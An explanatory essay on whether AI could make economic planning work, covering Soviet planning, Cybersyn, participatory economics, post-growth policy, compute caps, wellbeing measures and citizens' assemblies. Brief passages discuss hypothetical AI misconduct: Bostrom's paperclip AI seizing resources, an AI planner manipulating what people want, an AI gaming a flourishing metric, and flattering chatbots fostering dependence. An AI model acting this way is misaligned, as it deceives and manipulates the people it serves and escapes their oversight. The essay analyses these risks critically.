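| Multidimensional economy | Producers and public boards | Several separate measures | Trade-offs |

Soviet planners used "material balances", which listed all the sources of an important material on one side and all its uses on the other. They then tried to make the two sides match. This was hard because industries supply one another. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To deliver 100 more tonnes of steel, the country needs 50 more tonnes of coal, which need another 5 tonnes of steel, and so on. In total, it must produce about 105.3 more tonnes of steel. The economist Wassily Leontief's input-output equations give this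 total directly, but Soviet planners worked mostly by hand and calculated only the first few rounds. When supplies ran short, they usually cut deliveries to low-priority industries, especially those making consumer goods.

Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, wrote in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay that the Soviet government set 22 million prices and more than 90 million work quotas. He recalled another Soviet economist joking that a fully balanced plan for the next year would take 30,000 years to draw up, even with computers. Maltsev is a fierce opponent of socialism, but historians of all views agree that the system created bad incentives. A factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year, so managers hid what they could produce and hoarded materials. Targets set in tonnes encouraged factories to make things needlessly heavy. The system did much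 better at steel, weapons and rockets, where the state knew what it wanted and gave the work priority over everything else.

Computers might have helped with the balances. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a nationwide network for managing the economy. Officials balked at the cost, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, and ministries resisted a system that would have weakened their control over their own data.

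**Cybersyn.** Between 1971 and 1973, Chile's socialist government worked on a more modest system with the British management theorist Stafford Beer. State factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. If it found one, the factory had some time to fix the problem before the system alerted the next level of management. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and send the remaining trucks there. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was complete. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) argues that Cybersyn matters as an example of planning by feedback, but did not prove that anyone could optimise a national economy. Managers could use it to learn that a factory was producing less cloth than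 usual, but not whether the country needed more cloth.

**Labour-time planning.** In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) reassess the socialist calculation debate in light of advances in computing. In their design, people earn tokens for the hours they work, and each product's label shows the hours it took to make, including the hours spent on its materials. Shops adjust token prices until their stocks sell. If a coat that took 10 hours to make sells out at 14 tokens, planners order more coats, and if it sells for only 7, they order fewer.

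Computing a plan is no longer difficult. An economy with 10 million products would have an input-output table with 100 trillion entries, but if each product uses about 100 others directly, only about a billion entries are nonzero. A computer can start with a rough estimate of how much of each product to make and correct it repeatedly. In Fernández Salguero's simulated economy, each pass would shrink the error to about 55% of its previous size, so 20 passes would leave less than a hundred-thousandth of the original error. With a billion entries, this takes 20 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a minute. Choosing between different ways to make each product takes more computing, but faster machines help with that too.

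Mises's objection that labour time ignores the scarcity of materials is harder to answer. A platinum ring and a tin ring might take the same hours to make, yet platinum is far scarcer. Planners can add a charge for scarce materials or pollution, but then they need shadow prices as well as hours.

**Participatory economics.** Albert and Hahnel would replace both central planners and markets with negotiation between councils. A facilitation board announces provisional prices for goods, labour and pollution. Households and neighbourhoods say what they want to consume, and workers' councils say what they would produce and what they would need for it. The board compares the totals, revises the prices and asks everyone again. Only when the proposals fit together does production begin. With invented figures for bicycles, the rounds might go like this:

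| Round | Provisional price | Consumers ask for | Workers offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,300 | 900 |
| 2 | 240 | 1,120 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 250 | 1,075 | 1,075 |

The price adjustment resembles Lange's, but the workers make the proposals themselves, and their incomes depend on their effort instead of the market value of their work. Judging other people's effort fairly is difficult. A council that asks for more resources than its output justifies has to revise its proposal, which gives councils a reason not to waste inputs.

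Critics complain about the time it would take. If each of 200 million adults spent ten hours a year on proposals, that would be 2 billion hours, equivalent to about a million full-time jobs. That might be worth it for more control over the economy, and it is far less time than people now spend shopping. A bigger difficulty is that few people know in January what they will want in October. Households could submit broad categories and change them during the year, or let software draft proposals from past purchases. But if most people simply approved the software's draft, the system would lose much of the participation that is supposed to justify it.

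**A multidimensional economy.** The historian Aaron Benanav objects to organising an economy around any single number. In *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) asks how an economy could serve several aims at once, such as ecological sustainability, material security and meaningful work. In his design, firms deal with one another through associations, and public boards weigh several criteria when they decide which investments to fund. A board could therefore refuse to fund a profitable technology that it considered dangerous. Benanav has developed the design over a series of essays, the latest of which discusses the transition to it.

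The factory example shows why a computer can't do this job alone. Suppose a tractor causes 1 tonne of carbon emissions and a pump causes 3. The plan with 2 tractors and 6 pumps is worth 36 and emits 20 tonnes. The plan with 4 tractors and 3 pumps is worth 27 and emits 13. A computer can list the efficient plans, but people have to decide whether cutting emissions by 7 tonnes is worth losing 9 in output value.

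Benanav is right that these choices are political, but any choice implies a rate of exchange between the aims. A board that picks the cleaner plan implicitly values a tonne of emissions at 1.3 or more. If one board values a tonne at 1.3 and another at 13, they could get the same reduction in emissions at a lower cost by agreeing on a common value. Keeping the measures separate makes a decision easier to debate, but a large economy would probably still need something like prices to keep thousands of decisions consistent.

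### Planning inside large firms

Companies already plan on a huge scale. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give out free samples. Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Its central managers choose what each store stocks, so the chain works almost like a single warehouse. Some socialists point to Walmart as proof that planning works.

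Walmart shows that one organisation can coordinate an enormous number of goods. But it buys most of what it sells from other firms, at prices set by competition between suppliers, and if it plans badly, customers can shop elsewhere. Mises made a similar point in 1920 about state-owned firms, which he said could copy the methods and use the prices of the private firms around them. Walmart's yearly sales of roughly $700 billion exceed the GDP of many countries, but this comparison overstates how much the company produces, because most of that money pays for goods that other firms made.

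A firm also has a simpler aim than a country. Walmart's managers generally agree that it should make money, and they don't have to decide how much a society should spend on hospitals. The comparison is therefore good evidence about whether planners could do the computing, and fairly good evidence about whether they could collect routine information. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because Walmart can close a store while other retailers still serve the town, and weaker still about innovation.

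Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain with a model when planning by headquarters beats leaving decisions to local managers. A café manager who owns her café has a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could use that knowledge even if she left the chain. If only she can hold the knowledge, the chain does best when she owns the café as well. If AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, coordination becomes more important. With N shops, central ownership is sure to be better when:

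λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the shops, α is the share of that effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters, and K is the number of shops whose information headquarters can process. With 100 shops and α at 0.5, central control requires λ above 3.02 if headquarters can handle half the shops, and above 1.51 if it can handle all of them. Better AI favours central control because it raises K, which lowers this threshold.

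AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local managers. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters already has much of the tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people can't easily explain. A franchise usually gives its local managers a manual, while specialists at the centre understand marketing and supply chains. With AI, a restaurant owner could do those specialists' work and leave the franchise. The model treats AI as a tool of headquarters, so its prediction depends heavily on who gets the best systems. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about socialism.

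### What AI changes

AI most clearly improves computing, which is where planners needed the least help. The more interesting claim is that AI could find out what people know and want. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who says that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals. With AI, a planner might infer from a family's past choices that it would prefer a warmer house to a bigger car, or learn from a mechanic's repairs which parts are about to fail.

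Some of this is already possible. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can study experts' decisions, find patterns the experts hadn't put into words, and turn them into steps that novices can follow. This is evidence against the strong view that tacit knowledge always stays in people's heads. But the method starts with decisions experts have already made, so it needs people who keep practising the skill, or some other source of good decisions.

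Preferences are difficult to write down as targets. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examines how much of what people jointly prefer can be put into words or checked by a program. Coded rules captured as little as 13% of these preferences on some tasks, and missed at least 20% even in mathematics. An AI that learns to score well on such rules moves away from the preferences they leave out. A planner could instead use a model trained directly on people's judgements, which can reflect preferences they never put into words. But officials might then be unable to explain to a factory why it got less steel, which would make the decision hard to appeal.

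Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is much better at aggregating information than at eliciting it. People reveal what they want by choosing between products at real prices, and a stronger version of the claim is that their preferences don't fully exist until they choose. This is a good argument against replacing shops with an AI that guesses what everyone should get, but a weaker one against planning production, because a planner can keep the shops and watch what sells, as Lange proposed.

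Cosmos Institute uses the Sony Walkman to make its case about innovation. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. More data about what consumers said they wanted would not have helped, since people came to want a Walkman partly because it existed. An AI planner could respond by funding many experiments, including some it expected to fail. But the number of independent funders would still matter, because an inventor turned down by one investor can try another only if there is more than one source of funding. Morita succeeded inside a large hierarchy because he had the power to overrule it.

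Other critics doubt that AI can predict an economy at all. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that planners can't gather enough data to forecast complex systems, whose parts keep influencing one another. Entrepreneurs can't forecast them either, but a market has the advantage that many people act on different guesses, and the backers of a bad guess bear most of the losses. A planner could copy this by running small trials before applying a plan to the whole economy.

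*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations (2026)* formalizes Mises's argument mathematically and proves, within its model, that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible economy and policy goal, whether some allocation would achieve the goal. Such a result can hold even if most practical cases are easy. Computer scientists have known since 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely check that particular programs do. A planner only needs a good plan for one economy, so the proof leaves open how well an AI planner would do.

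Simulations have not settled the matter either. Fernández Salguero compared a computer planner with two simulated markets in an invented economy of 150 sectors. The planner averaged a loss of 0.10 on a scale combining unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. But as Fernández Salguero points out, the design favoured the planner. The planner had data on which industries supplied which others, which the firms in the market did not use. In one representative run, about 41% of sectors had no firm at all, so the market could hardly have served them. The model also assumed that the planner never violated people's rights.

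### Gaming and power

Real firms would have AI too, and a factory could use it to write convincing reports of shortages or to find the cheapest product that technically met a target. The planner could check those reports against satellite images, deliveries and electricity use, and catch many lies that a Soviet official would have missed. Better monitoring would help less where the planner doesn't know what honest work looks like or can't easily measure its quality. A hospital, for example, could meet its waiting-time target by treating the easiest patients first.

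A planner could also make its job easier by changing what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) notes that AI can shape the preferences it satisfies, which makes people's choices weaker evidence of their welfare. If a planner had too many bicycles and too few trains, persuading people to cycle might be easier than building trains. Companies already advertise for similar reasons, but they compete with other advertisers. A national planner that also advised people on what to buy might have no competitor, and satisfaction surveys would make its plan look successful.

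Markets may not spread information widely either. In a 2023 column, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Would AI enabled communism work*, Acemoglu accepted Hayek's argument that statistics can't capture some kinds of knowledge, and concluded that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle them. He then asked whether markets will still use dispersed knowledge if a few huge companies supply the AI that everyone relies on. Kulveit and colleagues, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, warn that such companies could also gain political power. A country might therefore have to choose between planning by the state and planning by a few private companies.

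A public planner would at least have a duty to the public, but voters would need ways to enforce it. The government could publish the plan's goals and data, let outsiders recalculate the plan with different weights, and give courts the power to overturn its decisions. Even then, the government's critics would face the same danger as under a state monopoly on AI, and could also lose their jobs and housing. More accurate planning would not reduce this danger, and the detailed personal data the planner needed would make it worse.

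A government could steer technology and still leave ordinary consumer goods to the market. To slow a dangerous kind of AI, it would mainly need to know about advanced chips, large data centres and their electricity supply, which a limited number of companies own. Hayek's argument is therefore much weaker against a plan for computing power than against a plan for the whole economy, which would require knowing about every shopkeeper's stock. The incentive problem remains, because companies would have good reason to hide chips or understate what they were training. Officials would also still have to judge which research was dangerous.

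## Economies that do not aim at growth

Even a perfect planner would need a goal, and most governments judge an economy mainly by the growth of its GDP, the market value of what a country produces in a year. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, two former heads of government, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), point out that GDP rises when loggers cut down a forest or workers clean up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after a child. According to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress in 1934 that they were a poor measure of the nation's welfare.

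Post-growth economists want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth and aim at wellbeing within environmental limits. Some favour "degrowth", in which rich countries produce and consume less, while others don't mind whether GDP goes up or down. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI and gives three reasons to give up growth as a goal: growth uses energy and materials, extra income does little for people whose needs are met, and growth in rich countries is already slowing. The last reason would no longer hold if AI made growth much faster. The other two depend on evidence that economists dispute.

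### Income, wellbeing and resource use

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at a household income of about $75,000, although richer people still rated their lives as a whole more highly. Matthew Killingsworth later collected 1.7 million reports of how people felt through their phones and found no plateau. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data and concluded that happiness keeps rising with income for most people, and levels off at around $100,000 only for the unhappiest fifth or so.

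Each doubling of income goes with roughly the same gain in happiness. A rise from $20,000 to $40,000 therefore adds about as much to a person's happiness as a rise from $200,000 to $400,000, at a tenth of the cost. This pattern supports redistribution more strongly than it supports ending growth.

Growth also raises everyone's income together, which might help less if people mostly care about how they compare with others. Average happiness in the United States has barely changed since the early 1970s, although income per person has more than doubled. Defenders of growth reply that the United States is unusual. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that people in richer countries are happier, that the gains don't stop above any particular income, and that happiness has generally risen as countries grew. Growth in rich countries probably still helps, but much less per dollar than in poor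 countries, where most post-growth writers would not restrict it.

The dispute over resources is about decoupling, which is relative when resource use grows more slowly than GDP and absolute when it falls while GDP grows. Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies and found that relative decoupling was common, but absolute decoupling was rare and too slow to meet climate targets. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel (2023) found 11 rich countries that had cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew, even after counting emissions from imported goods. At those rates, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%.

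Defenders of growth answer that past rates reflect weak policies and expensive clean energy, and that solar power is now cheap. Britain has roughly halved the emissions produced on its territory since 1990 while its economy grew by about 80%. To show how much growth matters, the table gives the yearly fall in emissions per dollar of GDP that a country needs, at different growth rates, to cut its total emissions by 7% a year. The two fastest growth rates come from AI scenarios that O'Neill and colleagues collected.

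| GDP growth per year | Required fall in emissions per dollar |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 2% | 8.8% |
| 18% | 21% |
| 30% | 28% |

At ordinary growth rates, ending growth would achieve only a small part of the needed reduction in environmental damage, and cleaner technology would have to achieve the rest. The case for a post-growth economy is much stronger if AI causes explosive growth, unless AI improves clean technology just as quickly.

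### How a growth economy might shape AI

The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that it is also an economic problem, because AI developed in an economy with the wrong goal will probably have the wrong goal too. They say that developing AGI in a growth-driven economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth, and they fear that a superintelligent system would treat people as resources for its own expansion.

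Taken literally, this claim is unconvincing, because companies don't train their models to raise GDP. Models learn mostly by predicting text and by earning good scores from human raters or automatic tests, and they could acquire a harmful goal that way under any economic system. A more plausible version is about incentives. A company that needs revenue may release a model before testing it properly, or train a chatbot to keep people talking. A post-growth economy could weaken those incentives, but engineers would still have to work out how to give a model the goal they wanted. An obvious test would be to compare models built by companies with models built by public bodies, which O'Neill and colleagues don't do.

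Their new evidence draws on a survey of 2.7 million people between 2013 and 2015. They scored 417 occupations by averaging the share of workers satisfied with their job and the share who said their work made the world a better place. They then compared the scores with two estimates of each occupation's exposure to automation.

| Estimate of exposure | Difference in score between no exposure and full exposure | Variation in scores explained |
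|---|---|---|
| 2013: probability that computers could take over the job | −16.6 points | 27% |
| 2023: share of tasks that software using language models could do in half the time | +4.6 points | 1% |

In the 2013 estimates, automation mostly threatened jobs that people disliked. In the 2023 estimates, which also expose teachers and therapists, the pattern is slightly reversed, but too weakly to mean much. The two estimates measure different things, so better technology doesn't fully explain the change. Exposure to automation may also make a job more enjoyable, for example if a teacher can mark homework in half the time. A survey that ended in 2015 can't show how people feel about working with AI.

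O'Neill and colleagues conclude that people should use AI for work they dislike and keep the work they enjoy. This leaves out the people the work is for. If an AI tutor taught algebra better than a human teacher, keeping the teacher would protect her job, but her pupils would learn less.

### The post-growth roadmap

O'Neill and colleagues match each problem they expect from AI with policies from the post-growth literature.

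| Problem | Proposed policies |
|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Job guarantee, shorter working hours, basic income or universal public services |
| Inequality rises | Progressive taxes, maximum incomes or wealth |
| Greater efficiency leads to more use | Resource caps, environmental taxes |
| Companies race each other | Democratic ownership, not-for-profit firms |
| Rich countries gain power over poor ones | AI as a global commons, international development of AI, new measures of progress |
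| Few people make the decisions | Direct democracy, economic democracy, public deliberation |
| People lose their sense of purpose | Job guarantee, collective limits on consumption, identities not based on paid work |
| AI pursues the wrong goals | A different economic goal, satisficing, tools instead of agents |

Under a job guarantee, the government would offer paid work in areas such as care, education or environmental restoration to anyone who wanted it. O'Neill and colleagues prefer this to a basic income because they think money alone would leave people without a purpose. But if machines could do the guaranteed jobs better, the workers might suspect that the government had invented the jobs to keep them busy.

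**Satisficing.** To satisfice is to get enough of several things instead of as much as possible of one. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom pointed out that even an AI told to make only a million might seize more and more resources to check its count, since it could never be completely sure the count was right. So besides a modest target, the AI would need limits on what it may do to reach it.

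Satisficing works better for governments. The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" sets minimums for social needs, such as health and education, and maximums for environmental pressures, such as carbon emissions and water use. A policy is acceptable if it keeps the country within all these limits, and a surplus in one area can't make up for a shortfall in another.

O'Neill and colleagues illustrate this with an invented scenario in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, and reduces pollution from farming, but worsens employment, equality, social cohesion, water use and climate change. These losses would not show up in a GDP figure. But the Doughnut can't show whether the scenario is better than today's world, because both fall outside the acceptable range. Humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, so for years to come governments will have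 to choose between options that all fall outside that range. Like Benanav's investment boards, they would need a way to weigh one failure against another.

**AI as a commons.** The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems without a central authority or private ownership. The users typically agreed how much each could take, watched one another and punished cheats, lightly at first. O'Neill and colleagues would apply this approach to AI through many overlapping bodies that regulate data, energy and computing power.

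Computing power best fits Ostrom's model of a commons, since chips that one group is using aren't available to another. But people can copy a trained model without using it up. The main danger there is misuse, which wide sharing makes more likely. The most successful communities Ostrom studied were also fairly small, and their members expected to deal with one another for years.

**Tools before agents.** The philosopher Ivan Illich distinguished tools that people control from tools that make people dependent. In this spirit, O'Neill and colleagues would favour specialised AI that helps people solve particular problems over agents that act on their own. They cite as examples AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world but not act in it.

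Such a policy would give up many of the benefits of AI agents but reduce the risk of losing control of them. It would be hard to enforce, because anyone can turn a question-answering model into a simple agent by writing a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries that action out. A regulator would probably have to restrict what AI systems can do without human approval, such as moving money or running laboratory equipment, instead of banning a type of model.

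### Capping energy and computing power

Efficiency alone may not reduce resource use, because people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that Google cut its emissions per AI prompt more than thirtyfold, yet emissions from AI kept rising. If emissions per prompt fell thirtyfold while the number of prompts grew 45-fold, for example, total emissions would rise by half.

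A cap prevents the rebound effect by limiting total use. The government issues a fixed number of permits, and companies that need fewer can sell them to companies that need more. If each company gets permits for 90% of its past use, the total falls by a tenth. Some carbon markets instead give out free permits in proportion to output, multiplied by a benchmark for efficient production. This rewards efficient firms, but unless regulators scale the permits down, the total can grow with output and the rebound effect can return.

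The main alternative is a tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses taxes that would make data centres pay for the strain they put on electricity grids and water supplies. With full information, a government could achieve the same result with a tax or a cap. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when it has to choose before it knows what the cuts will cost:

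Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

Here Δ is the advantage of a tax over a cap, and σ² measures the uncertainty about the marginal cost, which is the cost of cutting one more unit. C″ is how quickly the marginal cost rises as the cuts get deeper. B″ is how quickly the marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each further cut does less good. A cap is better when Δ is negative, which happens when the marginal benefit falls faster than the marginal cost rises.

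Suppose a government wants data centres to cut their electricity use by 20%. It expects the marginal cost of cuts to rise by $2 million with each percentage point, reaching $40 million at 20%, where marginal cost equals marginal benefit. But the true marginal cost is $10 million higher or lower at every point. With a tax of $40 million per point, companies cut 15% if costs are higher and 25% if they are lower, whereas a cap keeps the cut at 20% in both cases. The table compares each policy with what a fully informed government would have done.

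| Marginal benefit falls by | Loss with a tax | Loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million per point | $1.25 million | $20 million |
| $6 million per point | $56.25 million | $6.25 million |

The better policy therefore depends on the harm the government wants to prevent. Climate damage depends on all the carbon dioxide that has built up in the atmosphere, so a few years' emissions hardly change the benefit of cutting another tonne. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) reports that research on climate change strongly favours taxes for this reason. The case for a cap is stronger when a local grid is close to its limit, because a little extra demand could cause a blackout.

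For computing power, a cap makes sense if danger rises steeply beyond some scale of training. Weitzman gives a similar military example, a level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. Uncertainty about where the danger begins doesn't by itself favour a cap or a tax. But Weitzman's formula assumes that costs and benefits vary independently, and with AI they may not. A breakthrough could make computing power both more profitable and more dangerous. Under a fixed tax, companies would then use more of it just as the danger increased, which is another reason to prefer a cap. *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (2024) adds that permits are better than taxes when regulators can't even put probabilities on how steeply costs rise, as is probably the case with AI.

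A cap on computing power still controls danger only loosely. American export rules limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips, and Bornstein and Bedi argue that this encouraged DeepSeek to train strong models with much less computation. Such efficiency would help a cap meant to protect the environment, but it would weaken one meant for safety, which would have to tighten as methods improved. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) suggests weighting permits by risk, to reward developers who put safety first and accept independent evaluations.

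A country can also have a cap and still grow. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, governments sell tradable permits for robots and computing power. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a limit of fourfold growth in production each year and a price of about $200,000 per robot permit. At that price, permits for 10 million robots would raise $2 trillion, or about $5,900 for each American. Rodriguez and Cox write that GDP in the scenario still grows by around 85% by 2032–33, and that the permit money pays for a citizens' dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies must buy them before building, but that ownership would stay concentrated.

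### Measuring flourishing

A government that stopped aiming at GDP would need other measures of success. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), by an expert group the secretary-general appointed, proposes a set of indicators to complement GDP rather than replace it. Britain already publishes 59 measures of national wellbeing each year, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). British governments still talk mostly about growth, so publishing wellbeing measures is not enough to change a country's goal.

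*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes building such measures into decisions about AI. It divides flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and combines the six into a weighted total, F. An AI project's "return on flourishing" is the change in F divided by the resources invested.

Ruan and colleagues give an invented example in which a company introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Ruan and colleagues would send the project back for redesign, because they require more than a positive total. No dimension may fall below an agreed minimum, and no group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights, and no feasible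 alternative may do better.

These rules would prevent some abuses, but companies could still game the measures:

- **Changing who answers.** If 80 workers rate their wellbeing at 7 out of 10 and 20 rate it at 4, the average is 6.4. Dismissing the unhappy 20 raises it to 7. The rule about groups catches this only if somebody keeps surveying the people who left.
- **Improving the symptom.** A companion chatbot could make users report less loneliness while they see less of their friends. Ruan and colleagues describe a three-week trial in which people given more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting others in person and more likely to return to the chatbot.
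- **Choosing small projects.** A project that adds 2 points of flourishing for $1 million has twice the return of one that adds 10 points for $10 million, even if the larger project is the better use of the money.

The dangers are greater if an AI system pursues the measure directly. It might talk people into reporting contentment, like a national planner that persuades people to cycle instead of building trains. Ruan and colleagues say that their measure isn't ready to serve as an AI's goal. Yet they propose an objective for AI that combines profit with F, and gives F more weight as AI makes goods more abundant. The more weight F gets, the more a capable AI would gain from exploiting any gap between F and real flourishing. The measures would be safer if outsiders used them to check on AI systems than if the systems tried to maximise them.

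### Racing for security

O'Neill and colleagues expect a post-growth economy to slow the AI race because companies would no longer compete for profit. They say almost nothing about races between governments. The United States built the first atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, not to raise GDP, and it continued after Germany had surrendered. O'Neill and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in support of nationalising AI, but in the essay they quote, he wants a government project partly so that the United States can beat China.

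A simple model with invented numbers separates the two motives. Suppose racing brings a country economic gains worth 40 but creates accident risks equivalent to a loss of 30. A country that holds back while a rival races loses 50 in security. A post-growth country faces the same risks but places no value on the economic gains.

| Country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-seeking country holds back | 0 | −50 |
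| Growth-seeking country races | +10 | +10 |
| Post-growth country holds back | 0 | −50 |
| Post-growth country races | −30 | −30 |

A growth-seeking country races whatever its rival does, while a post-growth country races only if it expects its rival to. Two post-growth countries could therefore keep an agreement to hold back if each could check on the other, while two growth-seeking countries would both be tempted to break it. But a post-growth country facing a growth-seeking rival would still race out of fear.

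The model also assumes that a country gains no security from being ahead when its rival holds back. If such a lead were worth more than 30, the post-growth country would race in every case. It might also bring back growth as a goal, since a bigger economy can pay for a bigger army. During the Second World War, the American and British governments developed their national accounts partly to work out how much they could afford to spend on the war.

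## New ways for the public to decide the direction of technology

If a country gives up GDP growth as its goal, it has to choose another. O'Neill and colleagues would leave much of that choice to direct democracy and public deliberation. Elections are a poor way to steer a single technology, because each voter picks one candidate for their views on taxes, schools, AI and everything else. Polls are more specific. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could catch up. But people answer polls in seconds, and nobody has to act on the results.

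Several newer procedures are meant to improve on this. Each collects input from people, such as opinions or bets, and combines it by a fixed rule.

| Procedure | What people put in | Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Weeks of study and discussion | Members vote | Recommendations | Governments can ignore them |
| Pol.is | Short statements, and votes on other people's | Software looks for agreement between opposed groups | A map of opinion | Participants choose themselves |
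| Quadratic voting and funding | Voting credits or money | Extra influence costs more and more | A ranking or a budget | Fake identities and collusion |
| Futarchy | Bets | The policy with the better forecast wins | A decision | Prices can mistake correlation for cause |
| AI-mediated deliberation | Written opinions and criticisms | A model drafts statements and predicts support | A shared statement | Whoever runs the model can bias it |

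### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a kind of jury for public policy. Organisers invite people at random and balance the group so that it resembles the country in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts and campaigners, debate in small groups and vote on recommendations. Nobody can buy a seat or campaign for one. This is an advantage over a parliament when rich companies have a stake in the outcome.

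A random group of 99 people is less likely to reflect the majority view of millions when the public is closely divided. If 60% of the public would favour a policy after hearing the evidence, the group has about a 98% chance of producing a majority for it. If only 52% would, the chance is about 65%. Real assemblies may do worse, since most people decline the invitation and those who accept probably care more about politics.

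Ireland has the best-known record with citizens' assemblies. Courant's *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums* describes two designs used there. The Convention on the Constitution had 66 citizens and 33 politicians, and it led to the 2015 referendum that legalised same-sex marriage. A later assembly had 99 citizens and no politicians, and it led to the 2018 vote on abortion. Democracy Technologies' *Citizens' Assemblies Not Made to Legislate* counts four recommendations that reached a referendum, three of which voters approved. Voters rejected two more in March 2024, on the family and on care, so they have now approved three of six.

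I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* calls it striking that 64% of the assembly backed abortion without restriction and 66% of voters then voted yes. The match is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because voters were asked a different question: whether to change the constitution so that parliament could legislate. The 2024 defeats, with 67% and 73% voting no, are also hard to interpret, because the government had weakened the assembly's wording on care and voters never voted on the original.

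Most recommendations don't need a referendum, so politicians have decided whether to adopt them. According to politicalreform.ie's *What Happens After a Citizens' Assembly* (2018), the Irish parliament adopted most of the Convention's 12 proposals for reforming parliamentary procedures, while the government rejected the Convention's proposals on economic, social and cultural rights. Doyle and Walsh, who both advised the Irish assembly, stress in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* how much depends on the support of the parliamentary majority. The process is cheap, however. Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* (2025) puts the cost of Ireland's five assemblies in nine years at a little over €6.8 million, or about €1.4 million each.

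Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 randomly selected French citizens met for seven sessions to work out how to cut France's carbon emissions by 40% by 2030. They approved 149 measures. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "unfiltered" and committed himself to 146 of them, but a French president can't make parliament vote for a law. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) treats the episode as a warning about promises that a state can't keep.

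Roughly an eighth to a fifth of the convention's proposals became policy unchanged, depending on the count. European Alternatives, a campaigning organisation, found after two years that the government had adopted 18 of the 149 proposals unchanged, the rest only partially, and 26 not at all. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that 20% were implemented and another 51% were implemented in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation, which is a bad sign for AI because most of what people ask for there is regulation. It also responded better to detailed proposals. Some of the ideas had not been part of the political debate before the convention, so the members had some influence on the agenda even when the government did not adopt their proposals.

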